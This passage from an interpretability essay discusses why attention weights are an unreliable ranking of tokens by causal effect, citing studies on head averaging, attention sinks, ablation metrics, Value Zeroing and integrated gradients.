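Attention can rank tokens well in one layer and badly in another, as in Abnar and Zuidema's small encoder. Averaging across heads can also hide the few heads that matter for the answer, or give weight to heads that mostly attend to an attention sink.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context, measuring attention in a single layer and averaging it over the heads. A scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect on the model's behaviour. The only message that had an effect, a conversational one in the first person, ranked third. The attention ranking mainly followed how unusual the words were. Five kinds of message are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and another layer or head might have ranked them differently.

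The ranking of effects also depends on which output researchers measure. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it continue, plans and doubts mattered more, so no single attention ranking can match both measures. In one problem, where the model had to work out how many binary digits a number has, a sentence that proposed converting the number to decimal first made the right answer much more likely, but only if the model could continue and do the conversion.

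Some measures also miss real effects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that removing a head can change a model's confidence without changing the token it predicts. When the effects of removing 144 heads were measured by log probability, their ranking was almost the same on two separate sets of data, with a correlation of 0.974. When the ranking is this consistent, noise in the measured effects can't explain much disagreement, unlike in the resampling of sentences.

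Even within one head, how well attention weights rank tokens by effect depends on the intervention used to measure that effect. A sink token with a near-zero value vector has a large attention weight, but Value Zeroing barely changes the head's output, so the token's attention rank is far too high. The same rank can be correct when researchers delete the token and let softmax redistribute its weight, because this can change the output much more.

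Finally, a correlation depends on which tokens it covers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the effects of removing tokens with scores from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline input and the real one. The correlation was lower when every token was included, probably because most scores were close to zero and noise determined much of their order. Leaving out unimportant tokens can also lower a correlation, if a ranking separates important tokens from unimportant ones well but orders the important ones badly. Attention in the elliptic-curve network may be an example, since it separates prime positions from most others but ranks 11 far above 31.
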